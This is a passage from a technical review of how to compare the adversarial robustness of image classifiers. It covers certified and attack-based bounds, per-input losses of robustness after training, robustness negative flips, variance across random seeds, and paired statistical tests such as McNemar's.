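| | student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0 |
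| | student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The students have far higher certified accuracy in every row, but the teachers do better under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. "About 0" means the verifier certified none of the first ten images, which makes it a rough estimate. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still fail on all of the first ten about 6% of the time.

The two-bound test settles only the MNIST comparison. There, the student's certified accuracy (93.98%) is higher than the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack (93.83%), so the student is provably more robust on this test set. In the other rows, the student's certified accuracy is below the teacher's accuracy under attack, and the teacher has almost no certificates, so either network could be more robust.

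Reporting both bounds is more informative when both networks have had certified training. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST, using the same teacher and verifier for both. CC-DIST trains the student to match the teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities.

| Data and ℓ∞ size | Robust accuracy, AD-CERT | Robust accuracy, CC-DIST |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.20% to 68.38% | 59.80% to 69.97% |
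| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.60% to 36.46% | 34.55% to 35.69% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.68% to 30.68% | 23.57% to 32.66% |

AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy in all three rows, but CC-DIST does better under AutoAttack in the first and last. CC-DIST's lower certified accuracy in those two rows may only mean that it is harder to verify. At 8/255, AD-CERT's robust accuracy could be up to 1.91 points higher than CC-DIST's, but at most 0.09 points lower.

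## Inputs that become less robust after adversarial training

As the two-input example near the beginning showed, training can raise the robustness curve while some inputs become less robust. The curve also can't reveal how many inputs did. Take four inputs with these minimal adversarial distances:

| Input | Before training | After training | Paired change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | +0.07 |
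| 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | +0.01 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.07 | +0.01 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.06 | +0.01 |

Sorted by size, the distances after training are 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09. Each is 0.01 larger than the distance in the same position before training, so the new curve is never below the old one. But input 4's distance fell by more than half.

The same two curves would result if every input had gained 0.01, or if inputs 2, 3 and 4 had each lost 0.01 and input 1 had gained 0.07. The curves alone are therefore consistent with any number of losses from zero to three. Identifying the losses requires comparing each input's robustness before and after training.

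### The speed of the decision boundary

In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied how inputs become less robust during training. They calculated how fast the decision boundary moves towards or away from each correctly classified input.

Let φ(x, θ) be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so the boundary is where φ = 0. Let x̂ be the boundary point closest to the input x. The distance between them, R = ‖x̂ − x‖, is the input's margin, which equals its minimal adversarial distance. Training changes the weights θ at a rate θ′, and x̂ moves at a rate x̂′. The speed of the boundary is the rate at which R changes, and it follows in three steps:

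1. The point x̂ stays on the boundary, so φ(x̂, θ) remains zero. The effects of moving the point and changing the weights must cancel: ∇ₓφ · x̂′ + ∇_θφ · θ′ = 0.
2. Because x̂ is the closest boundary point, the direction in which the distance grows fastest is exactly opposite to the direction in which φ grows fastest. The gradient of the distance is therefore −∇ₓφ / ‖∇ₓφ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 for the ℓp norm.
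3. The rate of change of R is this gradient times x̂′. Replacing −∇ₓφ · x̂′ with ∇_θφ · θ′ from step 1 gives

speed = (∇_θφ(x̂, θ) · θ′) / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂, θ)‖_q.

The ℓ∞ norm has no gradient at some points, so step 2 needs a separate argument there, but the formula still holds with q = 1. The numerator is the rate at which training increases the correct class's lead at the boundary point. If it is positive, the network classifies that point correctly after the update, and the boundary moves away from the input. A given increase in the lead moves the boundary further where φ is flatter.

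We can check the formula on the two-pixel classifier from the beginning, with weights (3, −1), offset b = −1 and an input at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1. If training raises b at a rate of 1, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 3 + 1 = 4, so the speed is 0.25. Raising b by 0.04 therefore increases the distance by 0.01, to 0.11. For an input whose correct label is "negative", φ has the opposite sign, so the speed is −0.25 and the same update brings the boundary 0.01 closer.

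Xu and colleagues call this conflicting dynamics. A deep network's boundary can bend, so in principle it could move away from both inputs. But a step of adversarial training only has to reduce the average loss, so it may move the boundary closer to some inputs.

To measure how often this happens, they took two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks. One had ordinary training and no robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255, while the other had adversarial training and 42% accuracy under PGD. They ran one step of adversarial training on each network and computed the boundary's speed for the images used in that step. Among images with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the images on the first network and 29.4% on the second.

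A single step doesn't show that these images end up less robust, because later steps may move the boundary back. Xu and colleagues also scaled the speeds to a maximum of 1, so the scaled values don't show how much distance the images lost.

The margins come from an attack, which found good candidates for the closest boundary point on about 85% of the correctly classified images. Xu and colleagues excluded the rest. Even a good candidate may be closer to the image than neighbouring boundary points without being the closest overall. If the attack finds a boundary point at distance 0.025 that is moving towards the image, but misses one at 0.015 that is moving away, the measured margin shrinks although the true margin grows.

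An earlier study, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020), suggests one reason for the conflict. It used an attack to track average margins throughout training. With ordinary training, the averages fell after the first epoch. They stayed much higher with adversarial training, but the boundary kept moving closer to misclassified images. Mickisch and colleagues explain that the loss penalizes mistakes, so training pushes the boundary towards misclassified images to correct them. The boundary may also move closer to any correctly classified images in the same region, though averages can't show this.

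### Training on the margins

Xu and colleagues designed a training method, DyART, to reduce the conflict. It adds to the ordinary loss a cost that depends directly on each correctly classified image's margin:

h(R) = exp(−αR) / α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

Increasing a margin lowers the loss, especially when the margin is small. Images with margins above r₀ add nothing to the loss. On CIFAR-10, α was 3 and r₀ was 16/255, so an image on the boundary counts only about 1.2 times as much as one just below r₀. With these settings, the cut-off at r₀ is probably the main reason training prioritizes vulnerable images.

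Finding the closest boundary point normally requires a separate gradient for every class. DyART needs only one gradient because it replaces the highest competing score with a smooth approximation. The resulting "soft" margin is never larger than the true margin. As with certified distances, an increase in this lower bound may come partly from the bound becoming tighter.

Xu and colleagues compared one step of DyART with one step of adversarial training on the same networks and images. On the network with ordinary training, DyART still shrank the margins of 15.3% of images within 4/255 of the boundary, about half the 29.2% for adversarial training.

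They then trained larger CIFAR-10 networks from start to finish. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

| Training | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65 | 79.08 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 77.69 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 36.65 | 21.59 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 79.21 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 35.74 | 20.79 |

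DyART was the most robust of eight methods at the three smaller sizes and came second to TRADES at the two larger ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was the best of four methods at every size.

DyART's accuracy lead over adversarial training grows from 0.1 percentage points at 2/255 to 4.7 at 16/255, which is surprising for a method meant to favor the smallest margins. A likely reason is that DyART pushes the boundary away until an image's margin reaches 16/255, while adversarial training for the usual benchmark uses perturbations of 8/255. The accuracies don't show whether fewer images became less robust over the whole training run. To show this, Xu and colleagues would have had to compare each image's margin at the start and end of training.

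### Robustness negative flips

Researchers who study software updates for classifiers do compare the same images. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as an input that the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea to robustness. A robustness negative flip is an input that was robust at a given perturbation size before the update and is not robust at that size afterwards. In terms of distances, the flip rate is

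(number of inputs with dᵢ > ε before and dᵢ ≤ ε after) / n.

In the four-input example, robust accuracy at ε = 0.045 rises from 50% to 75%. Inputs 1 and 2 become robust and input 4 flips, so the flip rate is 25%. At ε = 0.025 there are no flips, because input 4 is still robust. The flip rate therefore includes only inputs whose robustness falls from above the chosen ε to below it.

Angioni and colleagues compute new adversarial examples for each network, so in a flip, the perturbed image that fools the new network can differ from the one that failed to fool the old network. The abstract of their first version could suggest that the image must be the same. In the journal version (2025), they refer instead to inputs on which attacks used to fail and now succeed.

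The experiment used seven defended CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, numbered M1 to M7 from least to most robust, and attacked 2,000 test images with 50-step PGD at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. When a more robust network replaced a less robust one, between roughly 2% and 6% of the images flipped. The table shows six of these updates, as percentages of all images. The "gained" column is calculated from the others by adding the flips to the change in accuracy under attack.

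| Update | Accuracy under attack, old | Accuracy under attack, new | Gained | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 to M5 | 58.45 | 59.35 | 7.20 | 6.30 |
| M4 to M5 | 59.10 | 59.35 | 5.70 | 5.45 |
| M1 to M5 | 55.85 | 59.35 | 8.90 | 5.40 |
| M5 to M7 | 59.35 | 63.30 | 8.90 | 4.95 |
| M6 to M7 | 60.55 | 63.30 | 6.75 | 4.00 |
| M1 to M7 | 55.85 | 63.30 | 10.70 | 3.25 |

In the first row, 144 images gained robustness and 126 lost it. The net gain of 18 images raised accuracy under attack by less than one percentage point.

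These updates replace one defended network with another. If the old network is undefended, the flip rate at 8/255 is almost always close to zero because hardly any images were robust at that size, and the losses appear only at very small sizes. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the distance from positive to zero for at least 5.3% of the images, but a flip rate at 8/255 would not count any of them.

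### Training against flips

To reduce flips, Angioni and colleagues fine-tune the new network with robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT). For each training image, an attack looks for the perturbed image x′ that maximizes the following loss, and training then adjusts the network f to reduce it:

γ · L(y, f(x′)) + α · D(f(x′), f_src(x′)) + β · [f_old is right on x′] · D(f(x′), f_old(x′))

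The first term is the usual adversarial loss. D is half the squared Euclidean distance between two networks' class scores. The α term keeps f close to f_src, the more robust network from which fine-tuning starts. The β term pulls f towards the old network only where the old network classifies x′ correctly, because the bracket is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The three weights add up to 1.

Angioni and colleagues tested RCAT on ten updates that improved both accuracy and robustness, choosing those with the highest flip rates. The average flip rate fell from 4.93% to 4.75%, a difference of about four images out of 2,000. The rate fell in seven updates and rose in three. In the update from M6 to M7, it rose from 4.00% to 5.00%. In the update from M4 to M5, RCAT left the new network less robust than the old one, with 58.45% accuracy under attack compared with 59.10%.

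RCAT reduced test error by 1.62 points on average and ordinary negative flips by 1.00 point, but robust error rose by 0.29 points. Two alternatives reduced ordinary flips further but made robustness flips more common. Positive-congruent training, which uses no attacks, increased the robustness flip rate by 11 points on average, and a version with adversarial training increased it by 2.2 points. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that RCAT only mitigates the problem.

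### Losses that may be attack failures

In a robustness flip, an attack fails on the old network but succeeds on the new one. The failure doesn't prove that the old network was robust on that input, so the apparent loss may only mean that the attack missed an adversarial example there.

A small miss rate could account for many of the flips. On M3, 1,169 of the 2,000 images withstood the attack. If 5% of these, or 58 images, were in fact vulnerable and the attack succeeded on all 58 after the update to M5, they would make up almost half of the 126 apparent flips. Images that only just withstood the first attack are also the most likely to fail the second. Attack failures on M5, by contrast, hide real losses, so the true flip rate could be higher or lower than the measured one.

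The two-bound test would show whether an image became less robust if there were a proof that the old network was robust on it at 8/255, but Angioni and colleagues used only attacks. The 2017 study computed exact distances, but each of the seven decreases it found among 35 pairs was in the distance to only one wrong label.

Ordinary negative flips are better evidence, because they require no search for adversarial examples. If the old network classified an image correctly and the new one doesn't, the image's distance has certainly fallen from a positive value to zero. In the ten updates, this happened to between 1.35% and 4.09% of the images. Angioni and colleagues report that very few images flip in both senses, so most of these images probably weren't robust at 8/255 before the update and lost less than 8/255 of distance.

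Some flips of either kind may also come from switching to a different network rather than from the new defense, as with the 12 ordinary MNIST networks. Angioni and colleagues don't measure how many do.

### Differences between classes

Losses may also be more common in some classes than in others. *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (Bosman, Münz and colleagues) computed certified distances for 100 test images of each MNIST digit on three ordinary networks, and found that one network can be more robust than another on one digit but less robust on a different one.

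Accuracy on each digit gives a lower limit on some of these losses. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of net and relu_4_1024, two of the networks whose robustness curves cross, on five digits over the whole test set.

| Digit | net | relu_4_1024 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 99.7 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 97.5 | 99.2 | +1.7 |
| 6 | 97.8 | 90.6 | −7.2 |
| 2 | 98.2 | 89.3 | −8.9 |
| 8 | 97.1 | 82.9 | −14.2 |

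If relu_4_1024 replaced net, at least 14% of the eights would go from a positive distance to zero, even though relu_4_1024 has the larger median distance overall. These losses are certain and concentrated in a few digit classes. But neither network was adversarially trained, so this comparison shows only what can happen when one network replaces another, not the effect of adversarial training.

Most of the evidence on adversarial training concerns differences in robustness between classes. *GF-Score* (2026) reports that Benz and colleagues found gaps of more than 30 percentage points in robust accuracy between classes, and that Tian and colleagues found the pattern to be systematic. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) attributes the gap to similarities between classes. Cats, for example, resemble dogs, birds and deer more than they resemble cars and trucks. Training on the average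 loss does not adjust for the classes that are harder to separate.

The gap in robust accuracy between classes can widen even when every class becomes more robust. Suppose an undefended network has zero robust accuracy at 8/255 on both cats and cars, and adversarial training raises it to 20% for cats and 70% for cars. The gap grows from zero to 50 points. Since undefended networks have almost no robust accuracy in any class at this perturbation size, nearly every successful defense will widen the gap.

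*Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that adversarial training often increases the differences in error between classes and lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. The lower accuracy implies that some images that were classified correctly no longer are, and these could be concentrated in the classes that are hard to separate. To test this, researchers would have to count flips for each class, but Angioni and colleagues give flip rates only for all classes together. The 2025 paper recommends changing the labels during adversarial training, which it says improves overall robustness and gives a better trade-off than the standard method.

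### Whether individual losses matter

Angioni and colleagues believe that reducing negative flips is as important in practice as improving overall accuracy. Their main example is malware detection. If an update causes a detector to miss a malicious program that it used to catch, its users are exposed to a known threat, even if average accuracy improves. Bosman and colleagues make a similar argument about classes, since some misclassifications are more serious than others. Mistaking a 130 km/h speed limit sign for a stop sign is much worse than mistaking it for a 120 km/h sign. A defense could increase the mean distance and still make the more dangerous error easier to cause.

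There are also reasons to accept some losses. Angioni and colleagues set a small tolerance for flips instead of forbidding them, partly because this leaves more room to reduce overall error when training images are noisy and limited in number. They prove that, under standard assumptions, limiting flips doesn't slow the usual rate at which a network's error approaches the best achievable error as the training set grows. But the best network within the limit may be worse on average than the best network without it.

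Some of the lost distance may also have been unnecessary. Xu and colleagues cite work by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who argue that adversarial training increases margins more than it needs to, which may be one reason it lowers accuracy. If attackers can only use perturbations up to 8/255 (about 0.031), an image whose distance falls from 0.08 to 0.05 is as safe as before. This reasoning doesn't apply to the shrinking margins that Xu and colleagues counted, since those were already below 8/255.

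How much a loss matters also depends on whether the attacker can choose the input. In the four-input example, an attacker who can use any input needs a perturbation of 0.03 after training instead of 0.02, so the defense has helped. But an attacker who must disguise input 4, such as a particular malicious program, now needs only 0.03 instead of 0.08. If a classifier rarely receives the same input twice, the robustness curve is a good guide to its future performance, unless the losses are concentrated in one kind of input. For a malware detector that repeatedly scans the same programs, the paired changes matter as well.

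## Sample size and random seeds

A comparison of robustness depends partly on chance, both in training and in the choice of test images. Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so a second run produces a different network. The test images are only a sample of the inputs the network may have to classify.

A random seed is a number that determines all the random choices in a training run. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much certified robustness varies between networks that differ only in their seed. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in a NASA collection of Mars images. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to prove each network robust on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

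| Data | ℓ∞ size | Mean share certified | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points |
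| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

(Le and Cao define an image as robust if its label can't change, whether or not the label is correct. The Mars frost networks get about one image in six wrong, so these shares may be higher than certified accuracy.)

Ordinary accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars frost. The standard deviation of certified robustness on MNIST was about 500 times as large at a perturbation size of 0.007. The best and worst MNIST networks differed by as much as 83 points.

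The stopping rule explains part of this contrast. Le and Cao ended each training run once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on Mars frost, so the accuracies were bound to be close together. No similar rule constrained the networks' robustness.

### Lucky networks and lucky images

Le and Cao tested whether a network whose seed gave it good results on some images would also do well on others. They split the 100 images in half and correlated the networks' results on the two halves. The correlation was between 0.97 and 0.99 on MNIST, but on Mars frost it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the perturbation size. They conclude that choosing the most robust of several networks may not give one that is more robust on new data.

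The small number of images may explain much of the difference between the two data sets. If the outcome for each image varied independently from one network to the next, the standard deviation over 100 images would be at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. The observed standard deviation on Mars frost was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six sizes, so chance outcomes on single images could account for a good part of it. On MNIST it was four to six times the 5-point limit, and the two halves agreed almost perfectly, so some networks really were more robust than others.

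Le and Cao doubt that more test data would reduce the variation. They are probably right about MNIST, but on Mars frost a larger test set would average out the chance outcomes. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only ten networks. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.31 is about −0.40 to 0.79.

### The comparison with published gains

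Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers from 2019 to 2026 that propose ways to increase certified robustness. The largest gain in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Since the largest standard deviations in the table exceed all of these gains, Le and Cao consider the published results unconvincing.

They support this with a chi-square test of whether the true standard deviation exceeds the two largest gains, 9.85 and 8.5 points. The evidence that it does is very strong for MNIST. For Mars frost, the p-value is 0.17 for the 9.85-point gain and 0.046 for the 8.5-point gain. But they tested only the largest of six standard deviations, and the other five are all well below 8.5 points.

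The MNIST result depends heavily on the perturbation size. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the mean share of certified images falls by about 30 points for each 0.001. If a network's images all lay 0.001 farther from the decision boundary than average, it would score about 30 points above the mean. By this rough estimate, a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a variation of only about 14% in distance. Adversarial training roughly quadrupled the mean distance in the 2017 study, and a 14% variation is too small to obscure that gain.

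Le and Cao count proofs but don't report how many searches ran out of time, so some of the variation may reflect how hard each network was to verify rather than how robust it was.

The most important limitation is that all 20 networks had ordinary training, while the surveyed papers propose methods for training or building robust networks. The standard deviation for an ordinary network is weak evidence of that for a robustly trained one, which has to be estimated from repeated runs of the robust method.

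### Seed studies of robustly trained networks

*CTBENCH* (2024) trained six certified-training methods with three seeds each. The table gives the range of standard deviations across the methods, in percentage points.

| Data and ℓ∞ size | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.05 to 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.04 to 0.72 | 0.09 to 0.68 |
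| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.09 to 0.49 | 0.18 to 0.62 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.09 to 0.45 | 0.19 to 0.42 |

Certified accuracy varies little between runs here, and on the colour images it varies about as much as ordinary accuracy. Three runs give only a crude estimate of each standard deviation, but all 30 estimates are below 0.7 points.

Two of the six methods, SABR and CROWN-IBP, come from papers in Le and Cao's survey. The largest gains in those papers were 7.26 and 9.85 points, more than ten times the largest standard deviation that *CTBENCH* found for either method. Variation between random seeds is therefore unlikely to explain these gains.

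At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, five of the six methods have mean certified accuracies between 34.89% and 35.32%. Their standard deviations are as high as 0.62 points, so a single run of each could put them in almost any order.

Adversarially trained networks vary about as little between runs when researchers measure their robustness with attacks. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five runs on CIFAR-10. Mean robust accuracy was 52.6% (standard deviation 0.18 points) with standard adversarial training and 54.91% (standard deviation 0.13 points) with the new method. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) lists five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Accuracy under PGD ranged from 22.12% to 22.52%.

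Other norms give similar results. In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021), the standard deviation over four runs was between 0.41 and 0.74 points for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs for attacks that may change 20 pixels. Robust accuracy hardly changed when Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four networks, so the attack's own randomness adds very little variation.

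Robust training can also be unstable. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) trained networks with interval bounds, using ten seeds for each of four combinations of dataset and architecture. The standard deviation of certified accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.3 was 0.56 points for a convolutional MNIST network but 2.45 for a fully connected one, whose results ranged from 65% to 74%. In another experiment, with deliberately loosened bounds, some runs failed completely, ending at 11.3%, about the level of guessing, and the standard deviation over four runs rose to as much as 22 points.

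Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained their one-step networks with five seeds because final robustness can vary a lot at large perturbation sizes. When some runs collapse and others don't, as in Pan's experiment, the mean describes none of the networks, so listing every run is more informative.

### How many training runs a comparison needs

If single runs have a standard deviation of s, and each method has k runs, the difference between the two means has a standard error of

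s · √(2/k).

For s = 0.5 points, the standard error is 0.71 points with one run per method and 0.32 with five. A difference of one point between two single runs could easily be chance, but the same difference between two means of five runs probably isn't. The 2.3-point gain in the CIFAR-10 example above is more than 20 times its standard error. For smaller gains, a t-test formalizes this comparison. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) used one on repeated runs under AutoAttack and found that slight improvements over two earlier methods were significant.

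This calculation assumes that researchers report all their runs, or a run chosen without looking at the results. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* reports 74% for the fully connected MNIST network in its main results, although the mean over ten seeds was 70.7%. According to the paper, the training settings had been tuned on the seed that gave 74%.

Tuning on the test images introduces a similar bias. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the practice as seemingly common in certified training. When they repeated their own CIFAR-10 tuning with a fifth of the training images held out as a validation set, the test results were always worse, though training on fewer images may have contributed. Rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds doesn't remove this bias, because the settings still suit that test set.

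### The chance of missing every loss

Even without any variation between runs, a small sample can miss the inputs that training made less robust. If a share q of all inputs became less robust, the probability that n independently drawn inputs include none of them is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a fraction q of inputs show a loss, a random sample of n inputs has a (1 − q)^n chance of containing none of them. That chance is 60% for ten inputs when q is 5%, and 37% for 100 inputs when q is 1%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one loss requires 299 inputs when q is 1%, and 2,995 when q is 0.1%.

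If a sample of n inputs contains none that became less robust, the true share of such inputs is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With a sample of 100, almost 3% of all inputs could still have become less robust.

These numbers assume that the evaluation recognizes every loss in the sample. If 1% of inputs are losses but loose bounds leave half of them undecided, only 0.5% of inputs are recognizable losses, and the required sample grows from 299 to 598. A sample of 598 is also required if 5% of the inputs become less robust in a class that makes up a tenth of the data. Someone who suspects a particular class can draw 59 inputs from that class alone and have the same 95% chance of finding at least one loss.

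### An interval for the share of losses

When a sample does contain losses, their number gives an estimate of q, and an interval shows how precise it is. The Wilson interval works reasonably well for small samples. For an observed share p among n inputs, its limits are

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

In the study by Carlini and colleagues, the distance fell for 7 of the 35 image–target pairs (20%), which gives a Wilson interval of 10% to 36%. The interval assumes independent observations, but these pairs come from at most ten images, and decreases in distance may cluster by image, as the attack's errors did.

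How much wider the interval should be depends on the correlation r between pairs from the same image. With m pairs per image, n pairs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent ones. Ten images and 35 pairs give m = 3.5. If r were 0.5, the 35 pairs would be worth about 16, and the interval would run from roughly 7% to 45%. If all pairs from an image always changed in the same direction, there would be only ten independent observations, and the interval would be 6% to 51%. The study doesn't report which images the seven pairs came from, so one can't estimate r from it.

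An interval also can't correct for the selection by timeouts, because the share of losses may be different among the unsolved pairs.

### McNemar's paired test

To test whether robust accuracy improved, one can compare two percentages or compare the results input by input. McNemar's test does the latter. It ignores every input with the same result on both networks and uses only the b inputs that are robust on the new network alone and the c inputs that are robust on the old network alone. If neither network is more robust overall, each of these b + c inputs is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The test statistic is

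(b − c)² / (b + c),

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. For small counts, it is better to calculate the probability from the binomial distribution, as for coin tosses.

Suppose that 1,000 inputs include 60 gains and 40 losses. Robust accuracy rises by 2 points. It also rises by 2 points with 21 gains and one loss, but the evidence is much stronger:

| Gained | Lost | Net gain | Statistic | Exact p-value | 95% interval for the net gain |
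|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 2 points | 4.0 | 0.057 | 0.0 to 4.0 points |
| 21 | 1 | 2 points | 18.2 | 0.00001 | 1.1 to 2.9 points |

With a fair coin, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 occurs in about one of 18 series of 100 tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 1 occurs in about one of 90,000 series of 22 tosses. A comparison that ignores the pairing doesn't distinguish these two cases. If robust accuracy is near 50%, its margin of error for the difference is about 4.4 points, too wide to detect a 2-point gain in either case.

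For this reason, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses McNemar's test to compare ten models on the same 1,445 prompts. Ten models allow 45 pairwise comparisons, and if all the models were equally good, about two of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The paper therefore requires a p-value below 0.05/45, or 0.0011, which the split of 21 to 1 would still meet.

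Pairing helps most when networks tend to fail on the same inputs. In *CTBENCH*, all six methods failed to certify the same 2,350 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255. If the failures were independent, there would be only about 35 such images. Based on the published counts, two of these networks give different results on about 15% of the images on average, compared with 48% if their failures were independent. An unpaired comparison would therefore need about three times as many images for the same precision.

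Some of the updates that Angioni and colleagues tested show little evidence of improvement under McNemar's test. In the update from M3 to M5, 144 images gained robustness and 126 lost it, which gives a statistic of 1.2. A split this uneven would often occur by chance. By contrast, 214 images gained robustness and 65 lost it in the update from M1 to M7, which gives a statistic of about 80.

A significant result means that gains outnumber losses by more than chance would explain. It doesn't mean that losses are rare, since 600 gains and 400 losses among 10,000 inputs would be highly significant. The test also applies only to the two networks compared. A new training run might give a different result, so a claim about the training method needs several runs as well as many inputs. Comparing two runs of the same method with different seeds would also show how many gains and losses occur when only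 the seed changes.

### Usual sample sizes

The number of test images varies by a factor of 1,000 between evaluations. For each sample size, the next table gives the 95% margin of error at a robust accuracy of 50% and the loss rate at which a sample would have a 5% chance of containing no losses. Both figures assume that the images are independent.

| Evaluation | Images | Margin of error | Share of losses missed 5% of the time |
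|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, exact distances | 10 | 31 points | 26% |
| Le and Cao, certified robustness | 100 | 9.8 points | 3.0% |
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing on ImageNet | 500 | 4.4 points | 0.6% |
| Scionis and colleagues, attack curves | 1,000 | 3.1 points | 0.3% |
| Angioni and colleagues, robustness flips | 2,000 | 2.2 points | 0.15% |
| Croce and colleagues, ImageNet | 5,000 | 1.4 points | 0.06% |
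| *CTBENCH*, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 1.0 points | 0.03% |

Samples of 100 images, like those of Bosman and colleagues, are common in studies that measure a distance for each image. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) used attacks to measure how adversarial training changes the distance to the boundary on 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class. They chose only images that the networks under study classified correctly, so the sample can't include any image that adversarial training caused the network to misclassify. A larger sample chosen the same way would have the same limitation.

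Samples are small mainly because verification is slow. In *CTBENCH*, verifying one network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 31 to 83 hours, depending on the training method, and training took 3 to 31 hours. Running ten seeds per method would therefore take weeks on a single machine.

A shorter time limit can make more runs feasible. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,585 hours to verify their selected SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, but only 227 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. The set of networks with the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy stayed the same. The time saved would be enough to verify about six more sets of networks, trained with other seeds.
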